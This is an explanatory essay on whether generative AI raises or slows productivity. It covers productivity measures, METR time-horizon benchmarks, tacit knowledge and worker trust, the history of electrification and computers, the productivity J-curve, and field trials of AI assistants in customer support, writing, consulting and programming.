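# Will AI raise or slow productivity? Capable tools, workplace gains, worker trust and shared knowledge

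## Productivity, tacit knowledge and trust: the terms of the question

Productivity is the ratio of what people produce to what they use to produce it. Economists follow it because income per head cannot keep rising in the long run unless productivity does. Several of the big increases in productivity growth came with a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks AI is plausibly the newest.

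AI here mostly means generative AI, which produces text, code, images or actions. Its familiar form is the chatbot, but agents that run on the same models carry out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision. These systems can do far more than they could two years ago, but gains in output per hour are hard to find outside particular settings. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports a dinner of personnel executives at which one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Brian Elliott of the consulting firm Charter told Peck that at almost every company, individuals say they get more done but the company sees hardly any result. People disagree about whether the tools are weaker than they look or firms have yet to learn how to use them, and much of the disagreement comes from using the word "productivity" for different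 things.

### Output per hour and output per input

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to measured labour and capital combined. The two measures can differ widely.

In a hypothetical office, ten people settle insurance claims. Each person works 40 hours a week and each claim takes an hour, so the office settles 400 claims in 400 hours, and its labour productivity is one claim per hour. Writing the decision letter takes 20 minutes of that hour. The office then buys an AI tool that halves the writing time, so a claim takes 50 minutes and the staff settle 480 claims in the same 400 hours. Labour productivity rises to 1.2 claims per hour, a gain of 20%.

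The tool cost money, and labour productivity takes no account of that. Total factor productivity does, because it divides output by a weighted combination of inputs, where each weight is usually the input's share of total cost. Suppose wages make up 70% of the office's costs and capital (premises, computers and, for simplicity, software subscriptions) the other 30%, and suppose the tool raises the capital in use by half. With every quantity set to 1 before the purchase, the new level is

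output ÷ (hours^0.7 × capital^0.3) = 1.2 ÷ (1^0.7 × 1.5^0.3) = 1.2 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 1.06

Total factor productivity rose by about 6%. The rest of the 20% rise in labour productivity came from giving each employee more equipment. If the tool had raised capital by 84%, the same 20% rise would have come entirely from the extra equipment, with no gain in total factor productivity. Vendors will naturally quote the labour productivity figure, so a finance director should ask for total factor productivity.

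Real firms sell more than one thing, so statisticians add up the money value of output and adjust for price changes. This works tolerably for steel but badly for services. A count of claims, for example, doesn't show whether the AI-written letters are clearer and lead to fewer appeals, or vaguer and lead to more.

### A faster task, a more productive firm, a faster-growing economy

The office's 20% assumed, generously, that staff spent every saved minute on another claim. Letter-writing had become twice as fast, but letters were only a third of the work, so 20% was the most the office could gain, and it may well gain nothing. If only 400 claims arrive each week, the staff have spare time and output per paid hour doesn't change. The same happens if every decision needs the signature of a supervisor who can read at most 400 files a week. Elliott describes a similar problem in software, where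 AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

Verification cost is the time an employee spends checking and correcting what AI produces, and it can cancel out the time AI appears to save. A handler who saves ten minutes on a letter and spends four checking it is six minutes ahead. One who spends twelve minutes checking has lost two minutes, and may not notice, since checking is less tiring than writing.

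A firm can also become more productive without any task going faster. It might abolish a form that nobody reads, or give difficult files to the people who handle them best. Or it might hire an outside contractor to write its letters. The contractor's hours don't count as the firm's, so the firm's labour productivity rises even though nobody is working better.

The calculation changes again when we move from the firm to the economy. To find an industry's contribution to national productivity growth, Syverson multiplies the industry's own productivity growth by its share of all hours worked. An industry with 5% of the hours that becomes 10% more productive therefore adds about half a percentage point, once. Firms also take some of their gains from other firms. If the claims office wins its extra 80 claims from a rival whose staff now sit idle, the office's gain is not a gain for the country.

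The national average can also rise when no firm has improved. If an economy has two firms with equal hours, one producing 1 unit per hour and the other 3, the average is 2. If half of the weaker firm's hours move to the stronger one, the average rises to 2.5, a gain of 25%, though both firms are only as productive as before. Syverson attributes the rise and fall of measured American productivity during the pandemic mostly to changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their capacity. So even if AI makes people twice as fast at writing a letter, it may not make their office twice as productive, and the national average may change for other reasons.

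### What "slowing" productivity would mean

Most of the argument about productivity concerns its growth rate rather than its level. Syverson estimates that American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Economists call the 2010s a slowdown, even though productivity rose, because growth had been roughly twice as fast between 1995 and 2004. If the difference between the two recent rates lasted a decade, it would leave output per head 7% higher.

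AI slows productivity if output per hour grows more slowly than it would have without AI. Suppose output per hour would have grown by 1.5% a year without AI, and enthusiasts had promised 4% with it. Growth of 2.2% would be disappointing, but AI would still have raised productivity. If growth were 1.2%, AI would have slowed productivity, even though output per hour still rose every year.

Much of the disagreement is about how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which nobody can observe. The 2010s rate is a poor stand-in. Syverson points out that the present acceleration began when AI investment was still quite small, and that it coincided with a burst of new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. Some of it would probably have happened without AI. AI could even have slowed growth, from 2.5% to 2.2% for example. No evidence suggests this, but the headline rate alone cannot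 rule it out.

A useful tool could still lower output per hour. People may use AI for work it does badly and then spend time checking its output. Firms may also spend money on AI that they could have put to better use. A third kind of fall, the productivity J-curve, is partly an artefact of accounting. Measured productivity dips while firms pay for training and reorganisation that the accounts do not record as investment, and rises later.

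Computers set off the same debate a generation ago. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The blog Standup Economist traced the remark to his New York Times book review of 12 July. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, American labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, as computers spread through offices. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.3% a year between 1979 and 1994.

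*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed several explanations, including that computers were not "everywhere" because they made up a relatively small share of the capital stock. The same could have been said of AI in 2022. It is harder to say now, because by 2025 AI-related building and equipment were clearly visible in the national investment figures.

Optimists about AI like to cite Solow's line because productivity growth did revive, to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. That precedent shows that gains can come after a long delay, but not that AI will bring them, since a technology that never raises productivity looks much the same in its early years as one that raises it late.

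### What the models can do in late 2026

Weak models would explain weak productivity gains, so it matters how capable present systems are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, produces the best-known measure of this, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent takes, since the agent usually works several times faster than the humans.

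In March 2025 the leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, measured by how long tasks take a person. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the measurement to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

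The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's earlier data, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons, however, could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. For a horizon of one 40-hour working week, that gives a range of about 17 to 92 hours. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so there is no reason to expect a narrower range.

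Either end of that range would be a remarkable advance on 50 minutes, but neither is strong evidence about how models would perform in an insurance office. Developers train models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and so works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried a task without checkable answers. It asked models to design new evaluations that its own researchers could use, and the researchers judged none of them useful. Models are improving even on this task. Faisal notes that METR rated one recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had placed every model clearly below.

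Tests on actual jobs have had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the test. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. According to Faisal, Naam found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time represent roughly 16 minutes of human work at OpenAI and nine at Google. The task lengths projected from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam, who is an investor as well as a writer, made those projections by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR's hours, which adds error, so the exact multiples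 deserve little weight. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on the work its employees assign them than on the tasks in METR's original set. A model can do very well on a well-defined programming problem that would take a person a week and still be unreliable on ordinary work that would take 15 minutes.

For a firm, the unevenness of an agent's performance across tasks may matter more than the average. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of a little over two hours. Among tasks near that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks fell into each group could get a great deal out of such an agent. The mapping problem is discovering where in a firm's work AI creates value, and no published benchmark solves it for a particular firm.

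### What employees know, and whom they trust

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from jobs partly because they are self-contained, so that a stranger can do them from the instructions alone. It compares its human testers to new hires or freelance contractors. Most real work draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with the existing system, and tacit knowledge.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down and may be unable to state fully. The term goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Common examples are riding a bicycle and recognising a face. Codified knowledge, by contrast, is recorded in manuals, data, code or other forms, so a newcomer or a machine can pick it up without meeting the person it came from. In 2014 the economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's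 paradox" for the difficulty programmers have in automating a task when nobody can tell them the rules.

Generative AI loosens that constraint because it learns from examples without anyone having to state the rules, but it still needs the examples. In the claims office, a handler with twenty years' experience may know that one garage pads its repair bills, that a certain kind of water damage usually means an old leak, and that a file "feels wrong" before being able to say why. The handler could write down the fact about the garage in one sentence, but might never fully put the feeling about the file into words. A record of which files the handler queried, and what came of it, would capture some of that judgment. As long as none of this is on record, even a capable AI tool in that office will lack it.

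A firm that wants more than generic help from AI depends on what its employees are willing to reveal. Knowledge withholding is an employee's deliberate decision not to reveal useful know-how to the employer. Managers can find it hard to distinguish from tacit knowledge, because both leave gaps in the manual, but the remedies differ. Better interviewing may help someone who cannot find the words, but it does little for someone who has decided to keep quiet.

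Surveys and managers often conflate two kinds of trust. Trust in the tool is the belief that its output is reliable enough to use. Trust in the employer is the belief that the employer will not use what employees reveal against them, for instance by raising targets or cutting posts. A demonstration or a better model can raise trust in the tool, but that trust should not exceed the tool's reliability, because a handler who believes every draft will send out wrong decisions quickly. Neither raises trust in the employer, and a more capable tool may even reduce it, because the handler has more to fear from writing down how the job works.

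Anthropic, which sells AI to companies, told prospective shareholders in 2026 that "the natural resistance to change within organizations" stood in the way of its growth. That explanation suits a supplier, but it leaves out the reasons employees might have. A claims handler who distrusts the tool may refuse to use it and say so, and the firm at least learns of the problem. One who trusts the tool but distrusts the employer has every reason to write the letter in ten minutes, say nothing, and hand in the same number of claims as last week. The office's output per hour then stays the same, even though the task takes half as long.

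## Why electricity and computers took years to raise productivity

A better tool can leave output unchanged for years even when nobody conceals anything. The standard example is the electric motor. In 1989, economists could not explain why rapid invention had brought so little growth. That year, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, the generator that supplied factories with electric power, in *Computer and Dynamo*. David argued that factories gained little from electricity until they gave up the layout they had inherited from steam, which took about forty years.

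### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it, even if that didn't suit the order of the work, and the whole shaft turned even when only one machine was in use. Devine (1983) cites estimates from engineering journals of the time that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

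Most early buyers of electric motors kept using shafts, but replaced one long shaft with several short ones, each with its own motor. Engineers called this group drive. A manager could stop one department without stopping the rest, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even at the top of both ranges the saving was less than 1% of that cost.

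Unit drive gave every machine its own motor. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so the motors' total capacity was often five to seven times what group drive needed, which looked extravagant. But the machines could now stand in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth across the building. Roofs without shafts could be lighter, and cranes could run beneath them. At an engineers' meeting in 1901, one professor summarised manufacturers' reports of 20 to 30% more output, or even more, from the same floor space, machines and workers. These were enthusiasts' estimates, but the gains they described were far larger than any possible saving on fuel.

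American factories were slow to switch to electricity. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, estimates that electricity supplied about 5% of their mechanical power in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Its share passed half only around 1919. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few chance inventions.

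David and Wright argue that the delay was mainly because the old factories still worked. An owner with a sound four-storey mill had little reason to knock it down to get a better layout. Power from the utilities was also expensive until its price fell sharply around 1914 to 1917.

Changes in the labour market also contributed to the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wage of industrial labour, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before. Employers therefore had a new reason to save labour and keep reliable staff. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these changes and electrification. Growth-accounting studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity to electrification.

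Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, tested this explanation on individual plants, using reports that North Carolina's cotton mills made to the state between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills with electricity rose from 5% to 83% in that period. Damron followed each mill over time and compared those that adopted electricity with those that did not. Adopters raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9% relative to the others. Extra machinery and power explained little of this gain, so Damron infers that the mills arranged their work better, though the reports did not record layouts.

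Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 10% more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined it with steam or water had no clear advantage. This fits David's account well, but the comparison is weaker than the first one because it does not follow the same mills as they electrified. The all-electric mills may have produced more because they were newer. Within the mills, the highest daily wages rose by 3 to 5% after electrification and the lowest did not change.

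### The computer paradox, the revival and the slowdown

David thought Solow's paradox had a similar explanation. Computers provided 0.56% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. When Solow made his remark in 1987, computers had spread about as far as electric power had in factories at the start of the century, roughly two decades before factory productivity surged.

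The personal computer also made it easy for firms to avoid reorganising. In the 1970s firms had bought dedicated word processors that closely fitted particular jobs, such as producing contracts, purchase orders and insurance forms. Personal computers replaced these machines in the mid-1980s because they could do many things. Individuals got a more flexible tool, but their offices worked much as before. In David's example, someone writing a business letter now had to think about style sheets, file storage, backups and faulty equipment, which could take up the time that the computer saved.

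In January 2000, during the US productivity revival of 1995 to 2004, David pointed to hand-held scanners, the internet, and networks that connected personal computers to a firm's central records. Unlike stand-alone computers, these technologies pushed firms to re-examine how work passed from one person to the next.

The revival did not last. Syverson (2022) reported in a talk on *The Productivity J-Curve* that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, it fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%. This may be partly because reorganisation raises the level of productivity once, after which growth falls back. A retailer that has rebuilt its stock control around scanners cannot make the same gain again. But this cannot fully explain the slowdown, because growth also slowed in Europe, which had never shared the American acceleration.

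### The same computers in different firms

Productivity growth did not accelerate in Europe, even though European firms could buy the same machines. Research on individual firms suggests the difference lay in how firms organised work around the machines.

A 2002 study by Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt combined data on large American firms' computers, output and staff with a survey of how the firms organised work. Firms with more computers tended to employ more skilled staff, rely more on teams and leave more decisions to employees. Computers, skilled staff and this way of organising work also raised productivity more in combination than separately. However, well-run firms may choose all three and be more productive for some other reason.

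*Americans do IT better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) compared American-owned establishments in Britain with those owned by other multinationals, using a British government survey that covers services as well as factories. The American-owned establishments got more productivity from their computers, and the gap was widest in the industries behind the acceleration in American productivity. If American firms did well out of computers because of something about America, such as its large market or light regulation, their establishments in Britain should have had no advantage.

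To check whether American firms simply owned better sites, the economists also looked at takeovers. Establishments became more productive in their use of computers after American multinationals bought them, but not after other multinationals did. Location does not easily explain this difference, though American buyers may have been better at spotting places that were about to improve.

The economists then combined data on firms in seven European countries with a survey of management practices. They found that most of the American advantage came from what they call tougher "people management", which covers how firms hire, reward, promote and dismiss staff. This differs from decentralisation, because a firm can leave decisions to its teams and still be slow to promote or dismiss anyone. In both studies, computers raised productivity more in some organisations than in others, but the practices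 linked to the larger gains were not the same.

### The productivity J-curve, step by step

Reorganisation takes people away from their ordinary work, and accounts usually treat the cost as an expense rather than an investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) works out how this affects productivity statistics.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It buys a new technology and moves ten of them to redesigning the work, which takes three years. During that time, the other 90 make 90 units a year. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to production and the 100 workers make 115 units a year.

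| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making units | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning the work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Units made per year | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Output per worker, counting the redesign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and stays down for three years because the accounts leave out the better way of working that the ten workers produced. The firm gave up ten units of output a year to get it. If the accounts valued the redesign at ten units a year, output would stay at 100 units and measured productivity would not fall.

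Later, the official measure overstates the gain in productivity instead. By the end the firm owns an asset that cost it 30 units but does not appear in its accounts. Suppose wear and a normal return on such an asset come to 20% of its cost, or six units a year. Then six of the 15 extra units come from the hidden asset, just as they would if the firm had bought a machine. Only nine are a gain in total factor productivity, but the official measure counts all 15 as one. Plotted over time, measured productivity falls below its starting point and then rises well above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

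The firm recovers its 30 units after two years of higher output. If the redesign had failed, output would have gone back to 100 and the firm would have lost the 30 units. For the first three years, the accounts would look the same whether the redesign succeeded or failed.

The error in growth rates disappears once firms spend on such assets at a steady pace, because the new assets they create and the old ones they use then grow at the same rate. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues find almost no J-curve for research and development, on which companies have spent steadily for decades. They find a large J-curve for software and a smaller one for computer hardware.

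Economists can use the stock market to estimate the value of assets that firms don't record. If investors value firms with more computers at more than their recorded assets, the excess suggests how much the unrecorded assets are worth. One study found as much as $11 of market value for every $1 of computer equipment. If investors are too optimistic, though, this method overestimates the value of the unrecorded assets.

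With this correction, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in the working paper of the same title, estimate that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The correction does not explain away the slowdown, because it adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. The initial 11.3% gap built up faster, largely from the 1990s onwards, so the correction adds more to growth during the boom than afterwards and, if anything, makes the slowdown worse.

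Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI could have caused part of the slowdown. For AI to explain all of it, firms would have had to invest about $107 billion in unrecorded assets in 2017. Measured corporate investment in AI was then $26 billion to $39 billion, so firms would have needed roughly $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for every measured dollar. The researchers thought this ratio was plausible, but AI investment had been several times smaller a few years earlier, so AI was unlikely to explain most of the slowdown.

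### AI in American factories

The most direct evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary paper, uses a 2021 survey of factories conducted with the US Census Bureau. This was before chatbots were widely used, so "AI" here means systems such as cameras that spot defects or software that predicts when a machine will fail. About 23% of plants used some form of it. Respondents at 43% of plants said cost had prevented or delayed AI use, while 28% cited the lack of a business use, 12% a lack of expertise and only 9% employees' attitudes. Plant managers usually filled in the form, so the answers may miss employee resistance that managers had not noticed.

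The economists combined the answers into an index of how widely each plant used AI and compared it with productivity. Among about 28,500 plants, those one standard deviation higher on the index (a typical step up in AI use) had total factor productivity about 1.3% lower, after accounting for size, industry, equipment, management practices and other software. The economists also followed about 55,000 firms from 2012, when they assume almost none used AI, to 2017. A similar increase in AI use was associated with a fall in productivity of about 2%.

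The third estimate is far larger and needs more caution. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so the economists looked for something that affects adoption but has no other effect on productivity. They used whether a plant reported a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants that did not report this obstacle scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the index and produced about 6% less per worker. The method attributes the whole 6% to that difference in AI use, which implies that a full standard deviation more AI cuts output per worker by about 54%. The same method gives a 44% fall in total factor productivity. If the plants differed in productivity for any other reason, the method would multiply that difference by about twelve.

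McElheran and colleagues tested whether expertise affects productivity other than through AI. In small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, expertise made no difference to AI use and no clear difference to productivity, as expected if AI is the only link. They also say that the 44% applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision to use AI depended on expertise. Even so, the method implies that a standard deviation more AI would cost the average plant about $11 million, its entire annual profit, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

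The losses were real as well as statistical. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people in the short run. The original J-curve theory is mainly about investment missing from the accounts, but these plants also seem to have had trouble fitting the new systems into their work.

Firms that used more AI in 2017 went on to grow faster through 2021. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the index was associated with about 0.8% more growth in employment, during a period when employment in the sector fell by 1.5%, and about 0.3% more growth in output per worker. The data cover only firms that survived, and McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the figures probably still overstate AI's benefits.

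Older firms and plants had the earliest and largest productivity losses. Estimates from 2012 to 2017 data imply that AI use was associated with higher productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lower productivity in older ones. Firms that aimed to grow through new products and markets also lost less than others.

McElheran and colleagues explain part of the older plants' loss by the practices they dropped. Plants at least 25 years old that adopted AI gave up some of their established management practices, which accounts for roughly half of their estimated loss. In particular, non-managers reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer employees knew the production targets. Such routines carry what workers notice on the line to the people who can act on it. In one American car plant, for example, workers wrote up problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to improve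 the process for everyone in a similar position. A factory that drops such a system when it installs AI may lose knowledge that the AI never had. The estimate of one half rests on the same expertise comparison as the 44%, so it is a strong hint rather than a measurement.

### How far the analogy holds

Electricity and computers are the usual precedents for AI because they succeeded, but a list of promising technologies drawn up in advance would have included some that disappointed. David mentions the atomic age, which promised power too cheap to meter. Nuclear stations supply plenty of electricity, but customers still pay for it by the unit. Resources can also go into what David calls blind alleys, ways of working that firms try and then abandon. A present dip in productivity is therefore weak evidence of a future rise. Even the manufacturing study shows a recovery only on average, and only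 among the survivors.

Electric motors in factories and computers in business equipment grew at almost identical rates over comparable early periods, about 26% a year. David used this match to answer critics who said computers were spreading too fast for the comparison to be useful, but he also warned that such matches are probably coincidences. The history of the dynamo did not guarantee that computers would raise productivity, or by what date they would.

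AI may spread much faster than electricity did. In Damron's data, plants more than 30 km from a hydroelectric station were less likely to have electricity, because many had no supply to buy. A firm that wants a chatbot usually already has the computers and internet connection it needs. Unlike an electric motor, AI can also help with the reorganisation, for instance by writing the software that a new process needs.

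But the slow part of electrification was rebuilding the factories, and buying a tool quickly doesn't make people agree on who should do what. Rapid improvement in the tools may even prolong the reorganization. David observed that constant innovation in personal computers kept users from settling into efficient routines. A mill that put a motor on every machine in 1922 could run that way for decades, but a claims office that redesigns its work around one AI model may find within a year that a newer model can do half of the new steps unaided, and then have to decide whether to pay for another redesign.

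## Measuring what AI does to a single task

Before a firm pays to redesign its work around an AI tool, it needs to know whether the tool makes the work faster or better. The cheapest method is to ask the people who use it, but their answers can be badly wrong. In 2025 a group of experienced programmers believed AI had cut their task times by 20%, but it had increased them by 19%. Controlled trials avoid that error, but their results differ, mostly because the participants, tasks and AI tools vary.

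### What a sound test needs

The effect of AI on a task is the difference between how the work goes with the tool and how it would have gone without it. Researchers can't observe both for the same piece of work, because a person who has written a letter once will write it faster the second time. They therefore compare two groups, and the comparison is fair only if the groups are alike in everything but the tool.

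The surest way to make the groups being compared alike is to assign people at random. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) shows how comparisons without random assignment can mislead. In the customer-support operation it studied, agents with an AI assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never had one. But the agents who got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. Their own rate rose by 25%, and some of that gain came from experience they would have picked up anyway. After allowing for the initial difference and the added experience, the economists estimated the assistant's effect at 15%.

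Researchers can randomly assign AI use by person or by task. Assigning it by task lets them compare each person's work with and without AI, so even a small trial can detect an effect. This works only as long as people are willing to do some of their tasks without AI.

Some people also don't use the tools they are offered. If access to a tool raises average output by 4% but only 40% of staff use it, the gain per user is about 10%, assuming the offer makes no difference to those who don't use it. Both figures are correct, but a firm buying a licence for everyone should plan on the 4%.

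Speed alone can mislead, so good trials also have graders score the quality of the work without knowing which pieces involved AI. Researchers need to choose the unit of output in advance, because AI can inflate a count such as lines of code without adding anything useful. They also need to time the work as it happens, with a clock or a screen recording, rather than ask people afterwards how long it took.

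Studies report results as a percentage change in either the time per task or the number of tasks done per hour, and the two are easy to confuse. A worker whose task takes 40% less time can do 67% more tasks an hour, because 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67, while one whose task takes 19% more time can do 16% fewer. Careful researchers also give a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. If that range includes both time saved and time lost, the trial has not settled whether AI sped up the work or slowed it down.

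### How an assistant spread the best agents' methods

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that sells business software to small American firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions in typed chats that lasted about 40 minutes. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT, the company gave some agents an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models. The economists had data on 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the assistant.

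Managers decided which agents got the tool and when, so this was not a full randomised trial. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's results before and after getting the tool, using agents who did not yet have it to account for seasonal changes and growing experience. The company had earlier run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents. The economists could not identify its control group, but the 22 agents who got the tool improved by a similar amount compared with other agents.

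Each chat took 3.7 minutes less with the assistant, and agents handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and the satisfaction of their customers hardly changed, so the extra speed did not come from worse answers. Gains varied widely around the 15% average. The weakest fifth of agents, judged by their earlier performance, resolved 36% more problems an hour. The strongest fifth did not improve, and they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly less satisfied customers. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

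Much of this pattern comes from how the developers built the assistant. They trained a general language model further on the company's past chats, labeled by whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered that agent a top performer. Top agents, for example, tend to ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis, and a model trained this way can reproduce the habit without anyone having written it down. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its suggested replies were close to what an expert would have typed next, so they offered more to novices than to experts.

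Other evidence fits this explanation. Weaker agents' wording moved closer to that of stronger agents. Agents who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained nearly 25%, against 10% for those who followed them least, though people who expected to benefit may also have been more willing to follow them. Agents also learned from the tool, since even when it failed and offered no suggestions, they did better than they had before it arrived.

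The top agents followed the AI's suggestions more and more often, although doing so made their conversations slightly worse. Their chats also help train the next version, so if they stop writing their own replies, later versions will have less expertise to draw on.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Using the AI cut response times by about 12% for the weakest fifth of agents. The top fifth became about 9% slower, and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points.

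### Writing, and a problem chosen to defeat the AI

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a randomised trial run in January and February 2023. The trial recruited 453 graduates online who worked as marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, personnel staff or managers. Each did two short writing tasks typical of their job, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. Three professionals from the same occupation graded each piece without knowing whether AI was involved. A single mark would have been unreliable, because two graders' marks for the same piece had a correlation of only 0.44. The software also saved a copy of each text every minute, so the measure of time spent did not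 depend on participants' own reports.

The control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group 11 minutes less, a saving of 40%. Quality rose by 18%. People who had scored badly on the first task saved about as much time as those who had scored well, and they also improved their marks, while the high scorers' marks stayed the same. Since 10 to 20% of the control group seem to have used ChatGPT anyway, the true effect of using it was probably larger.

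Participants in this trial contributed little beyond their requests to ChatGPT, at least on tasks that needed no inside knowledge. A third handed in ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and those who edited it were typically active for only a few minutes afterwards. Participants' grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output that Noy and Zhang gave the graders separately. Two weeks later, most of those who said ChatGPT was no use in their real jobs explained that it lacked knowledge of their customers or products.

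Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, looked for GPT-4's limits. They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, about 7% of those below management level, to no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants developed a new product and planned its launch, work the researchers had split into 18 tasks. Those with AI finished 12% more of these tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher.

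Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The right answer required checking a spreadsheet against interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 60% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. Both kinds of task were ordinary work at the same firm, and nothing obvious showed on which kind AI would do harm. This is the mapping problem on the scale of an afternoon's work, and also an example of consultants trusting the tool more than its reliability justified.

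### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

Programming has been studied in more trials than any other occupation. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, took 56% less time than those without it. But a basic web server is a standard exercise, so the model's training data probably included many examples, and the programmers did not have to fit their code into anyone else's.

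*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three trials of Copilot in ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials in 2022 and 2023 with 4,867 developers in total and randomly chose who got access first. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. Junior developers and recent hires were more likely to adopt it and gained more from it.

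The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders raised this to 42.5%, but the company soon opened the tool to everyone, which ended the comparison. Most developers also completed no tasks in a typical week, so the weekly counts varied widely.

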